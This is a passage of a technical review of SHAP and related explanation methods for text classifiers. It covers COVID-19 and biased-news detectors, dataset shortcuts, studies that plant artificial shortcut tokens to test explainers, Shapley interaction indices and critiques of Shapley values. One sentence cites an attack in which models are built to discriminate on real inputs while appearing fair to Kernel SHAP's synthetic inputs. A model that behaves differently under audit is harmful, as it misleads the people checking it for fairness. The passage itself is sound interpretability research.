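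The same idea suggests two simple tests for any emotion classifier. The first uses an emotional word in a sentence that expresses no emotion, such as "my hands are cold" or "the film is called *Fearful*". If the classifier still predicts an emotion and the word still has a high attribution, it has learned the word rather than the feeling. The second test expresses an emotion without using an emotional word, as in the sentence about the surgeon. A classifier that still predicts the emotion has learned more than emotional vocabulary, but its SHAP plot may be hard to read, as with sarcasm, because no single word conveys the dread.

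## Fake news and biased news: dataset cues and evidence of falsehood

The truth of a news claim usually depends on facts outside the text, whereas a reader can usually tell from a review's words whether it is favourable. González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, give the example of a tweet stating that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) "currently reports 99031 deaths" from COVID-19. Such a statement is accurate for about a day, but its wording stays the same afterwards. A classifier that receives only the text can't look up the count, so it has to use whatever separated true from false examples in its training data, such as style, topic, source and names.

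Some of these cues are also informative outside the dataset. For example, a health agency's figures are more likely to be right than a forwarded rumour. Other cues result only from how researchers collected the data. If they took their true examples from official accounts that nearly always add a link, a classifier can score well just by detecting links. Cues like this, which predict the label in one dataset but have no bearing on the task, are called shortcuts.

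Even a perfectly faithful high attribution in a news text shows only that the classifier used the word, not that the word is evidence about the claim. In a film review, a word like "excellent" is usually both used by the classifier and evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

### Loaded words in biased news

Bias resembles sentiment more than falsehood does, because it depends partly on wording. Ghosh compared two detectors that label single news sentences as biased or neutral. Both were trained on BABE, a collection of expert-labelled sentences. One is called bias-detector, and the other is a RoBERTa model with extra pre-training for the news domain.

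The words with the highest mean absolute attributions for bias-detector include "boasted", "bloated", "dubious", "antisemitic" and "skeptics". The domain-adapted model's list also includes "antisemitic" and "dubious", along with "heartlessness", "flippantly" and "lashed". An editor might query most of these words in a news report, but a neutral report of an antisemitic attack has to use "antisemitic".

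The word lists look alike, but the detectors make different errors. Ghosh's published scores fit a test set of 1,000 sentences, which gives these counts:

| | bias-detector | Domain-adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sentences found, out of 559 | 448 | 394 |
| Biased sentences missed | 111 | 165 |
| Neutral sentences wrongly flagged, out of 441 | 37 | 12 |
| Precision (share of flagged sentences that are biased) | 92.4% | 97.0% |
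| Recall (share of biased sentences found) | 80.1% | 70.5% |

Ghosh gives false-positive rates of 15.6 percent (37 of 237) and 5.7 percent (12 of 212), but these are the shares of wrongly flagged sentences in the samples used for SHAP. Each sample contained 100 correctly flagged sentences, 100 correctly cleared ones and every false positive, so false positives were overrepresented. Among all neutral sentences in the test set, the rates are 8.4 and 2.7 percent.

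Ghosh supports the difference in false positives with McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the examples that only one of them gets wrong. But the result, *p* = 0.017, covers all errors, and bias-detector makes fewer of those, 148 against 177. Ghosh's conclusion still holds, because the same formula applied to false positives alone gives a *p* value below 0.001, even in the least favourable case, where the two detectors never misclassify the same neutral sentence.

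The domain-adapted model avoids 25 false alarms but misses 54 more biased sentences. That trade-off might be acceptable to a newspaper that publicly accuses other outlets of bias, but probably not to an editor who wants a list of sentences to reread.

Bias-detector's SHAP attributions were stronger in its false positives, where the mean absolute value was 0.0354, than in its correct detections. The domain-adapted model's attributions were weaker in its false positives, at 0.0215, than when it was right. It was also less confident in its false positives than bias-detector was, giving them an average probability of bias of 0.673, compared with 0.796. Ghosh concludes that the evidence behind bias-detector's predictions is stronger when they are wrong than when they are right. Anyone who treated vivid highlighting as a sign of a reliable prediction would therefore be misled.

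Mean absolute attribution is a poor measure of evidence, however, because it ignores direction. Some of the strongest words in bias-detector's false positives counted against bias, including "said" (−0.130), "tuesday" (−0.113) and "could" (−0.109). A sentence with strong words for both labels can have a high mean but little net support for either. The same total also gives a higher mean in a shorter sentence, so with only 37 and 12 false positives, a few short sentences could affect the result. Comparing net attributions in sentences of similar length would be a fairer test.

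Ghosh suggests that the words with negative attributions point to interactions or missing context that word-level SHAP can't capture. That may be true, but the negative attributions alone aren't enough to show it. The base value and the attributions still sum to the model's output, so the base value and the positive attributions must outweigh the negative ones.

Individual words show more clearly how context matters. "Illegal" has an average attribution of 0.349 in bias-detector's correct detections but 0.140 in its false positives. The domain-adapted model gives "claims" an attribution of 0.206 in its false positives, and related forms such as "claimed" also appear in its correct detections. A reporter can use "claims" to cast doubt on a speaker or simply to attribute a statement.

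The samples contained no false negatives, although these make up 75 percent of bias-detector's errors and 93 percent of the domain-adapted model's. Ghosh's explanation of why the models fail therefore leaves out most of their errors. Some of the missed sentences may be biased without using loaded words, for example by presenting only one side's account, and a ranking of loaded words can't show how the detectors handle them.

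### Removing links and names from COVID-19 tweets

González Silot and colleagues examined a RoBERTa-based model for detecting disinformation, pre-trained on 97 million tweets. They fine-tuned it on the Constraint dataset, which has 5,600 true and 5,100 false texts about COVID-19. The true texts came from Twitter, while the false ones came from Twitter, Facebook, WhatsApp and fact-checking sites, so signs of a text's source could help predict its label. The model had a macro-F1 score of 98.41 percent.

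Across the whole dataset, SHAP gave high attributions to "$" and "URL", as well as to "cdc" and the geographical term "southern". The dollar sign came from the study's own preprocessing, which had replaced each link with "$URL$" and each hashtag with a similar marker. The model had apparently learned to use the presence of a link or hashtag to separate the classes. "Cdc" is a more ambiguous cue, because naming a health agency can be a sign of a careful report, but anyone can add the name to a false one.

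They then changed the data in two rounds and retrained the model after each:

1. They deleted links, emoticons, user mentions and hashtags. Macro-F1 fell to 97.80 percent. The new SHAP ranking consisted of ordinary words and names, including "Rwanda", "Tanzania", "Netflix" and "Nicaragua".
2. They used a second model to find names and replace each with one of four categories: person, organisation, location or miscellaneous. Macro-F1 fell to 96.34 percent.

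González Silot and colleagues explain that some names are rare in the dataset and appear mostly in one class, so a classifier can easily use them as shortcuts. One of their examples says that Bolivia approved the use of chlorine dioxide against COVID-19. When "Bolivia" is replaced with "location", nobody can check the claim, but the classifier still labels it true or false, so it is not checking facts.

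To see whether the changes helped on unfamiliar data, they trained models on each of three COVID-19 datasets and tested them on all three, before and after applying both rounds. The macro-F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Constraint | 98.50 | 96.95 | −1.6% |
| Constraint | CTF | 31.49 | 54.00 | +71.5% |
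| Constraint | COVID-19 Fake News | 55.04 | 58.98 | +7.2% |
| CTF | CTF | 96.50 | 96.50 | 0% |
| CTF | Constraint | 26.10 | 66.31 | +154.1% |
| CTF | COVID-19 Fake News | 30.95 | 41.89 | +35.3% |
| COVID-19 Fake News | COVID-19 Fake News | 99.14 | 90.29 | −8.9% |
| COVID-19 Fake News | CTF | 54.16 | 52.93 | −2.3% |
| COVID-19 Fake News | Constraint | 25.37 | 66.71 | +162.9% |

The main result is an average improvement of 65.78 percent on external data, the mean of the relative changes in six external tests. González Silot and colleagues give one of these changes, a rise from 30.95 to 41.89, as 1.29 percent, but it is 35.3 percent. Correcting this raises the average to about 71 percent. Either average sounds more impressive than the scores themselves because relative gains are large when the starting point is very low. On average, external macro-F1 rose from 37.2 to 56.8 percent, while random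 guessing would give about 50.

Three of the starting scores are lower than a classifier would get by giving every text the same label. To score that badly, a classifier has to be wrong more often than right. This could happen if a cue indicated true news in one dataset and false news in another, or if two datasets coded their labels in opposite ways. The researchers could rule out the second explanation by reading a few predictions.

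Five of the six external scores improved, which is reasonable evidence that the cleaning helped. It is much weaker evidence that SHAP helped, because nobody tried cleaning the data without it. Removing links and user mentions from tweets is routine, and the COVID-19 Fake News dataset already excluded them, along with hashtags and emoji, to standardise the text. The second round also replaced every name that the software recognised, whether or not SHAP had ranked it highly.

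The already cleaned dataset contained no links or hashtags even before the first round, so the drop in its internal score from 99.14 to 90.29 percent presumably came mostly from replacing names. Names must have carried a good deal of information about the labels. Since there were no links to remove from the training texts, the rise from 25.37 to 66.71 percent on Constraint must have come from replacing names, cleaning the Constraint test texts, or both. External scores after the first round alone would help to separate these effects.

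A better test of SHAP would compare three versions of the training data. In one, researchers would remove the cues that SHAP had led them to suspect. In another, they would remove the cues they suspected after reading the tweets and counting how often each word appeared with each label. In the third, they would remove equally common words at random. Word counts could probably have revealed that "Rwanda" appeared mostly in one class. SHAP also shows whether the trained model responds to the word, and the experiment would measure how useful that information is.

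### COVID-19 detectors on unfamiliar news

Other detectors also lose accuracy when the news changes. Warman and Kabir (2023), in *COVIDFakeExplainer*, compared BERT with a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word in both directions. They used two datasets. CoAID consists mostly of real health news, while C19-Rumor consists mostly of false rumours and has more about China, Wuhan and the early outbreak. The accuracies were:

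| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | CNN | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | CoAID | 98.2% | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| C19-Rumor | C19-Rumor | 94.6% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| CoAID | C19-Rumor | 54.8% | 55.8% | 50.9% |
| C19-Rumor | CoAID | 99.4% | 49.1% | 50.0% |

The last two rows use equal numbers of real and fake items, so guessing would score 50 percent. BERT's advantage over the CNN disappeared when both were trained on CoAID and tested on C19-Rumor. When trained on C19-Rumor and tested on CoAID, BERT scored 99.4 percent, better than when it was trained on CoAID itself, while the other two networks did no better than guessing. Warman and Kabir infer that C19-Rumor represents CoAID well but not the reverse. If so, training on C19-Rumor should have helped the CNN too. Before accepting the 99.4 percent, one would want to check that this copy of BERT had not already been exposed to CoAID,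 for example in an earlier training run.

Warman and Kabir put BERT into a browser extension. When a user selects text on a web page, the extension returns a label and colours the words according to their SHAP values. Warman and Kabir did not explain the CNN with SHAP, so their comparison doesn't show whether BERT and the CNN relied on different words.

Warman and Kabir hope that explanations will help users understand "why an article is fake", but at best the colours show why BERT labelled it fake. The extension can also colour the words of a story unlike anything in BERT's training data, where the label may be little better than a guess. Warman and Kabir left the evaluation of the extension to future work. Other researchers have tested the separate question of whether highlights like these affect readers' trust in COVID-19 news.

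Kanneganti (2023), in *A New cross-domain strategy based XAI models for fake news detection*, varied how closely the training topics matched the test topics. A BERT classifier was 84 percent accurate on COVID-19 news when trained on COVID-19 news, and 57 percent accurate when trained on politics, finance and other news with no COVID-19 examples.

Kanneganti explained a few sentences from each experiment with SHAP and three other methods. In a true sentence in which doctors in New York City "say" that kidney injuries are causing a strain, SHAP found that "doctors", "say" and "york" supported the label "real". LIME found that "experts" and "say" played a similar role in another sentence. These examples suggest adding "Experts say" to the start of "Bananas can prevent new covid infections", which the classifier trained on COVID-19 news correctly labelled as fake. If the label changed to "real",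 the classifier would be responding to wording that any author of fake news could copy.

### Dialect, dates and Feature 566

*An algorithmic system for arabic fake news detection using neural networks* (Saad, Abdelrazek and Abdelmaksoud, 2026) uses a dataset of 7,474 Arabic articles in which the label is closely tied to the source. About 45 percent of the articles came from established news agencies and served as real news. Another 30 percent came from blogs, public Facebook pages and other user posts, which contained more misinformation, and the researchers checked these by hand. They translated the remaining quarter from English-language datasets. Any sign of where an article came from could therefore help a classifier predict its label. Their best system was 95.5 percent accurate.

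CAMeLBERT, a BERT model for Arabic, turns each article into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a small neural network then uses to label the article. Saad and colleagues trained only the small network. They applied SHAP to the 768 numbers for up to 500 test articles, using 100 training articles as the background. Features 566 and 729 were among the highest-ranked inputs.

These attributions may accurately describe the small network, but nobody knows whether Feature 566 reflects dialect, topic, length or a mixture. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that such features have no explicit linguistic meaning. They also argue that the spread of attributions over many numbers confirms that the classifier uses the "full contextual richness" of the embedding. A simple cue could produce the same spread, because CAMeLBERT may represent the difference between formal and informal Arabic in hundreds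 of numbers.

The LIME plots from Saad and colleagues, which do use words, are much more informative. Colloquial Egyptian expressions meaning "they are saying" and "hey people" supported the label "fake", while "announced", "Egypt", "December" and "2025" supported "real". They conclude that the system has learned to recognise a source's authority from its style, which fits the theory that misinformation in the Arab world often spreads through informal channels.

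That may help decide which posts to check first. But the same pattern would appear if the classifier had only learned to distinguish Facebook posts from agency reports. It could then label a true warning written in dialect as fake and an invented story in formal Arabic with a date as real. Rewriting true reports in dialect and false posts in formal Arabic would show whether the label depends on the facts or the style.

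SHAP could also have provided word attributions here. To use LIME, Saad and colleagues wrote a function that converts altered texts to embeddings and returns the probability of each label, and SHAP's text method needs the same kind of function. Their SHAP plots are unreadable because they treated the embedding's numbers as the players, not because of any limit of SHAP or CAMeLBERT.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

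In these studies, nobody knows exactly which cues the classifier uses, so there is nothing to check the explanations against. Some researchers have therefore planted shortcuts in training data to test whether an explanation method finds a cue they know the model relies on.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They took a copy of some texts, inserted artificial tokens and set the label according to those tokens, whatever the rest of the text said. Adding these examples made the datasets 20 percent larger. The shortcuts were of three kinds:

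- One token: "#0" meant one label and "#1" the other.
- Two tokens together: "#0" or "#1" determined the label only if a third special token was also present.
- Two tokens in order: the label depended on whether "#0" or "#1" came first.

Tests on texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label confirmed that the models had learned the shortcuts. Models trained on the altered data labelled nearly all of these texts correctly, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent. On ordinary test texts, the shortcut lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a standard test would not have revealed it.

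Bastings and colleagues then measured how many of the planted tokens each explanation method ranked at the top, looking at one position for a single token and two for a pair. For BERT, the results across the three datasets were:

| Planted shortcut | Gradient length | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 99% | 98–100% | 69–99% |
| Two tokens together | 87–99% | 59–88% | 50–62% |
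| Two tokens in order | 96–100% | 71–78% | 47–71% |

Gradient length measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in the numbers that represent a token, regardless of the direction of the change. This simple method did best for BERT, but for an LSTM it often found only about half of the planted tokens in two-token shortcuts. A method that works well on one architecture therefore may not work well on another.

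The experiment did not include SHAP; the closest method it included was LIME, which works much like Kernel SHAP. Based on LIME's results, SHAP would probably find a single-word shortcut, such as a link marker, in most cases, but it is less certain to find a shortcut that depends on a pair of words. Two tokens that matter only together share the credit, so other words can outrank them more easily.

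LIME's results also depended on the replacement token. For pairs in the shorter film reviews, it found 88 percent of the planted tokens when it replaced hidden words with the unknown-word token, but only 62 percent with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT handles the unknown-word token better because that token appears during fine-tuning. SHAP's default masking for BERT may have the same weakness.

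Even a perfect ranking helps only if someone recognises the shortcut. The researchers knew that "#0" was artificial, and it would look strange to anyone, but a real shortcut can look sensible. A reader who would have been alarmed by "#0" might be reassured to see "cdc" at the top of a COVID-19 classifier's word list.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied that problem using images. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and photographs of dogs. They tested four gradient-based attribution methods, including integrated gradients, but not SHAP. When an image contained the tag or stripes, the attributions usually highlighted them, so someone who already suspected that the model relied on the tag could confirm it. The methods struggled to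 highlight the blur even when it was present. For images without the planted signal, the attributions gave no clear warning that the model was defective.

Some attributions also gave false alarms, partly highlighting the tag for models that hardly responded to it. The dummy property of Shapley values gives SHAP some protection against this, but only for tokens that a model ignores completely.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The median ratings for the defective classifier were:

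| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attributions (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been warned about possible shortcuts and saw concept scores, which measure how much a model depends on a named concept, rejected the defective classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned. But unwarned participants who saw attributions gave the defective classifier a median rating of 3 and a sound one a median of 4, so the attributions made them hesitate without convincing them that something was wrong.

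Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticising the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used alongside the user study. On one of these measures, an ideal explanation scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965, so a high score is weak evidence of a good explanation.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether the explained model relies on a shortcut. For each planted signal, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30 of each.

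With attributions for images of simple shapes, it was right 80 percent of the time for a small square, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was also right 84 to 90 percent of the time on images without the planted signal, if they came from the class associated with that signal. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain substantial information about shortcuts, but often in a form that people can't see.

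Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people failed to recognise a defective model is compatible with Cardozo and colleagues' finding that the explanations contained traces of the defect. But the second classifier had been trained on 70 models with the same planted shortcut, whereas someone examining a single new model would not know the shortcut in advance. A practical warning based on those traces would require a detector that works on shortcuts absent from its training data.

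Text has one advantage over images, because the highlighted parts are words a reader can recognise. "Rwanda" and "Netflix" stand out in a list of influential words for a COVID-19 classifier, even if nobody had thought to look for them. A formal or informal style is harder to spot, because it can affect many common words slightly without making any of them stand out. SHAP also gives no attribution to absent words, so a global ranking based on tweets without links can't show that the classifier uses links.

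The first clear sign of trouble for González Silot and colleagues could have been the fall from 98.50 to 31.49 percent on another dataset, which can be measured without an explanation method. SHAP then helps narrow down the cause. If "Rwanda" ranks highly, researchers can replace it with "Kenya" or "Uganda" in many tweets and see how often the label changes. If the classifier uses the name as a shortcut, the replacement should weaken that effect, even though the new sentence is just as plausible. Researchers can also delete the highlighted words, as other studies of fake-news classifiers have done.

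## What one score per word leaves out

In the first section's example, "not good film", the word "good" has a Shapley value of 0.5, although deleting it would raise the score. This happens because "good" and "not" interact.

### The interaction between "not" and "good"

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. For two words, it is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither:

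$$-1.5 - (-0.5) - 2 + 0 = -3$$

The word "not" alone lowers the score by 0.5, and "good" alone raises it by 2. If the classifier added these effects, "not good" would score 1.5. The phrase actually scores −1.5, which is 3 lower.

The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two words. "Not" gets −0.5 − 1.5 = −2, and "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The 0.5 combines the positive effect of "good" on its own with half the interaction, and a reader who sees only the total can't separate them. If "good" added 1 instead of 2 when "not" was absent, and still subtracted 1 when "not" was present, its Shapley value would be 0, even though adding it would change the score in both cases.

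A second classifier, with no interactions between words, would produce the same SHAP plot if it had the same base value and always added −2 for "not" and 0.5 for "good". The two classifiers would give the full text the same score, but deleting "good" would raise the first classifier's score by 1 and lower the second's by 0.5.

In longer texts, the interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over them. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on approximating Shapley values and interactions, gives the formula, here in the notation of the first section:

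$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-2)!}{(p-1)!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr)$$

For "not" and "good", *S* is either empty or contains "film". Each case has a weight of 1/2 and a difference of −3, so the index is −3.

*TN-SHAP-G* interprets a positive index as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. "Superb" and "excellent" might add 2 each but only 3 together, an interaction of −1. But "not" and "good" also have a negative interaction, even though "not" reverses "good" rather than repeating it. A reader needs the separate effects as well as the index to tell the two cases apart.

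Interactions also depend on whether the output is measured in log-odds or probability. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and two words each add 2, with no interaction. The probability is 50 percent with neither word, 88 percent with one and 98 percent with both, so on the probability scale the words have an interaction of −28 percentage points.

### Interaction indices and current software

A text of 24 tokens has 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three, so researchers usually compute interactions only up to a chosen size, often pairs. They must then decide how to handle the effects of larger groups. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), the original interaction index from 1999 does not satisfy the efficiency property, so its values need not add up to the model's score. Later indices satisfy it in different ways.

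The choice makes no difference for "not good film", because only two of its words interact. It does for "waste of time", the phrase that adds 1 to a negative score only if all three words are present. Stopping at pairs gives these values:

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| k-SII | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
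| Faithful Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

k-SII corrects the original index so that the total is right. Shapley–Taylor assigns the effects of larger groups entirely to the pairs, and Faithful Shapley looks for the words and pairs that best fit the scores of all subsets, as *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains. Two of the indices give each word a negative value, although adding a word never lowers the score. Interaction values can therefore be as easy to misread as single attributions.

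The software package shapiq computes values for both single words and pairs of words. Its worked example, *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, uses a DistilBERT classifier and the text "I really loved this amazing film". The Shapley values are 0.156 for "amazing", 0.147 for "loved" and 0.137 for "really". The classifier may treat "really" as praise in itself or as a word that strengthens "loved", and a single score per word cannot show which. The software estimates six single values and 15 pairwise k-SII values from 50 altered texts. Six words have only 64 subsets, so an exact calculation would take little more computation.

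The full text scores 0.472 above its fully masked version, while a negative example of the same length scores 1.521 below its own. The scale therefore probably runs from −1 to 1, with six mask tokens scoring about 0.5. If so, the score can rise only about 0.5 above the masked version, and "loved" and "amazing" could have a negative interaction even if the classifier treated them as separate pieces of evidence.

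In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) caution that attention weights do not directly determine the output and provably cannot be Shapley values, though they might seem to reveal interactions with less computation because each one links two tokens. They combine attention weights with the score's sensitivity to them and use the result to define simpler games. In one of these games, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of its tokens' individual numbers, so there are no interactions and each token's Shapley value is its original number.

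### Why attention does not add up word weights

Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a single-layer transformer cannot equal a sum of fixed token weights on every text, apart from trivial cases such as a constant score. The proof uses texts that repeat one token:

1. Take the texts "good", "good good", "good good good" and so on. If "good" has a weight of 1.5, an additive model's score rises by 1.5 with each copy.
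2. In the transformer, every copy starts as the same list of numbers, so attention gives each of *k* copies a share of 1/*k*.
3. The average of *k* identical lists is the same list, whatever *k* is.
4. The rest of the network receives the same input every time and returns the same score, so it cannot match the additive model.

With more layers, every copy leaves each layer with the same list as the others, and the argument repeats.

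In BERT, position information makes copies of a repeated token differ. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size still could not undo the averaging for every possible text. BERT's classification token can also receive a smaller share of attention as copies are added, which lets the average change with length. The repeated-token argument therefore does not directly apply to BERT in normal use.

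In experiments with unmodified models, Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words, gave each word a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and drew the labels from the resulting log-odds. Simple fully connected networks learned this additive rule fairly well, but transformers gave almost the same score however often the word "perfect" appeared.

They also applied Kernel SHAP to the repeated texts. The rule that generated the labels gives each "perfect" a value of 1.5, but the attributions for BERT and GPT-2 were higher than that in short texts and lower in long ones. SHAP may still have described the transformers correctly, because if the total stays the same, equal shares have to shrink as the number of copies grows. The attributions did not match the rule because the transformers had not learned it. That is a serious problem for researchers who use a classifier to learn about the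 data, but not for those who want to know what the classifier does.

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each token a value *v* and an importance *s*. The log-odds of a text are a weighted average of its tokens' values, and the importances set the weights:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose "good" has a value of 2 and an *e*<sup>*s*</sup> of 4, and "film" has a value of 0 and an *e*<sup>*s*</sup> of 1. "Good film" then scores 4/5 × 2 = 1.6, and "good good film" scores 8/9 × 2 ≈ 1.78. More copies of "good" bring the score closer to 2 but never above it.

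However, SLALOM cannot reproduce the negation in "not good", because it averages the words' scores and an average cannot be lower than its lowest value. If "not" alone scores −0.5 and "good" alone scores 2, SLALOM's score for "not good" must fall between them, but the invented classifier scores it −1.5. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases.

One test measured how well each explanation predicted the change in score when up to ten random tokens were removed from a text. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70 percent lower than the next best method's. However, the version of SLALOM tested had been fitted to the same kind of text, with a few random tokens removed. The SHAP predictions relied on the assumption that removing a token lowers the score by that token's attribution, which the Shapley formula does not guarantee.

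In a deletion test that used only the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032 across three transformers (lower is better). SLALOM took about 4 seconds per text and SHAP about 12. For someone who only wants to know which words rank highest, SLALOM's main advantage is therefore speed.

The evidence that SLALOM's two numbers, value and importance, measure different things is mixed. Values had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with word weights from a simple word-counting model, compared with 0.34 for importances. But the two predicted almost equally well which words people had marked as relevant, with scores of 0.716 and 0.724, where 0.5 is chance.

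Defenders of SHAP can reply that Shapley values do not assume an additive model. The formula accepts any payoff, and *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes its purpose as reducing the scores of all subsets to one value per feature. Leemann and colleagues even discuss how to compute Shapley values for SLALOM.

This reply shows that the theorem does not make Shapley values invalid for transformers. The values −2 and 0.5 are correct averages for "not good film", and both include the interaction. But they are poor predictions of how the score changes when a word is removed. To predict that, a reader needs the interactions, or simply the score of the shortened text.

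### Word order

"Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. SHAP masks words but doesn't reorder them, so it never uses the classifier's score for the second phrase when explaining the first. Any effect of a word's position is therefore combined with the effect of the word itself in a single attribution. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects by scoring reordered inputs as well as masked ones.

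Their toy example is a sequence of three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves, drawn in that order. Items drawn before the bag are lost. After the bag, a hat is worth 3 and a matching pair of gloves is worth 2. The total is 0 because the hats come before the bag and the gloves don't match. Every subset also has a payoff of 0, so every Shapley value is 0.

In a random order, a hat comes after the bag half the time, so a hat and the bag together are worth 1.5 on average. Splitting this equally gives each hat 0.75 and gives the bag 0.75 for each of the three hats, or 2.25 in total. The gloves get 0 because two right-hand gloves never make a pair. Hill and colleagues call an item's average contribution over all orders its value importance. Its position importance is the slope of a line fitted to its contribution as it moves from first place to last. Under these rules, a hat contributes more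 when it comes later, and the bag contributes less.

They also tested OrdShap on film reviews with a DistilBERT classifier, treating each sentence as one feature. Rearranging the sentences hardly changed the predictions. Word order within sentences could still matter, because the test moved whole sentences and so kept every "not" in its own sentence. OrdShap's value importance did slightly better than Kernel SHAP when only the top-ranked sentences were kept and then shuffled (0.866 against 0.863, higher is better), but slightly worse when those sentences were masked (0.779 against 0.766, lower is better).

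Using OrdShap on single words would be harder. Even six words have 64 subsets and 720 orders, or 46,080 combinations, so the method relies on sampling. Sentences that are both shuffled and masked are even less like a classifier's training data than sentences that are only masked. A straight line also cannot represent a rule such as "'good' counts against the film if it comes directly after 'not'", because the rule depends on the neighbouring word, not on how late "good" appears.

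### Does a Shapley value measure importance?

Other objections apply to Shapley explanations of any model. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that these explanations are unsuitable as a general measure of importance. Their case has three main premises:

- Both common ways of filling in missing features have serious faults. Plausible replacements can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, and independent ones test the model on unrealistic inputs.
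- The additivity property, without which the Shapley value would not be unique, has no clear justification for models whose features interact.
- People want explanations for particular purposes, such as changing an outcome, and Shapley values are not designed for them.

Masking avoids crediting words the model ignores, but it produces unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the unusual inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair. The same attack might be easier with text, because a mask token is an obvious sign that the input is not a real document.

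To illustrate the premise about additivity, they use a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of 0. Its expected output is 0 unless every input is known, so all inputs get equal credit, even if one is far larger than the rest. Each word in "waste of time" gets 1/3 for a similar reason. Equal credit seems fair there, since all three words are necessary, but the three values don't show that each word has no effect without the others.

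A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when increasing it would lower the score. For example, if a person's score is 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the population, the average score is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 has a score of 2, so the Shapley value of *x* is 2. That person might conclude that a higher *x* would help, but 1 is already the best value. Similarly, a writer who saw 0.5 for "good" in "not good film" might replace it with "great", and the score could easily fall further.

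One published reply is to choose the payoff to suit the question. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values a family of definitions, because the background data determine what a feature's absence means. Albini, Dervovic and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, build the background from counterfactual examples, which show how an input could have led to a different outcome. On public datasets with tree-based models, their method outperformed existing methods on a score they designed for this purpose.

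With ordinary masking, SHAP explains why a review scored higher or lower than a row of mask tokens, which few readers want to know. Comparing the review with a lightly edited version that has the opposite label could be more useful, but someone would have to write or generate the edits.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, a problem that better masking would not solve. The proof, which was checked in the Lean proof assistant, requires only that comparably good models can differ in which feature matters more. In film reviews, "Star" and "Wars" nearly always occur together, so one copy of BERT might rely on the first word and another copy on the second. A ranking faithful to each copy would then change from one copy to the next.

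### Large values for irrelevant words

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. A set is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. The paper argues that exact Shapley values can mislead because they sometimes give credit to irrelevant features.

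One of their examples has three yes-or-no features. If the first is 1, the output equals the second feature; if it is 0, the output equals the third. For the input (1, 0, 1), the first two features guarantee an output of 0, so the third is irrelevant. When the payoff is the average output over all ways of filling in the missing features, the Shapley values are, in order, −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8. The third feature gets 1/8 because it would matter if the first feature were unknown.

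*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in functions with arbitrarily many yes-or-no variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP score.

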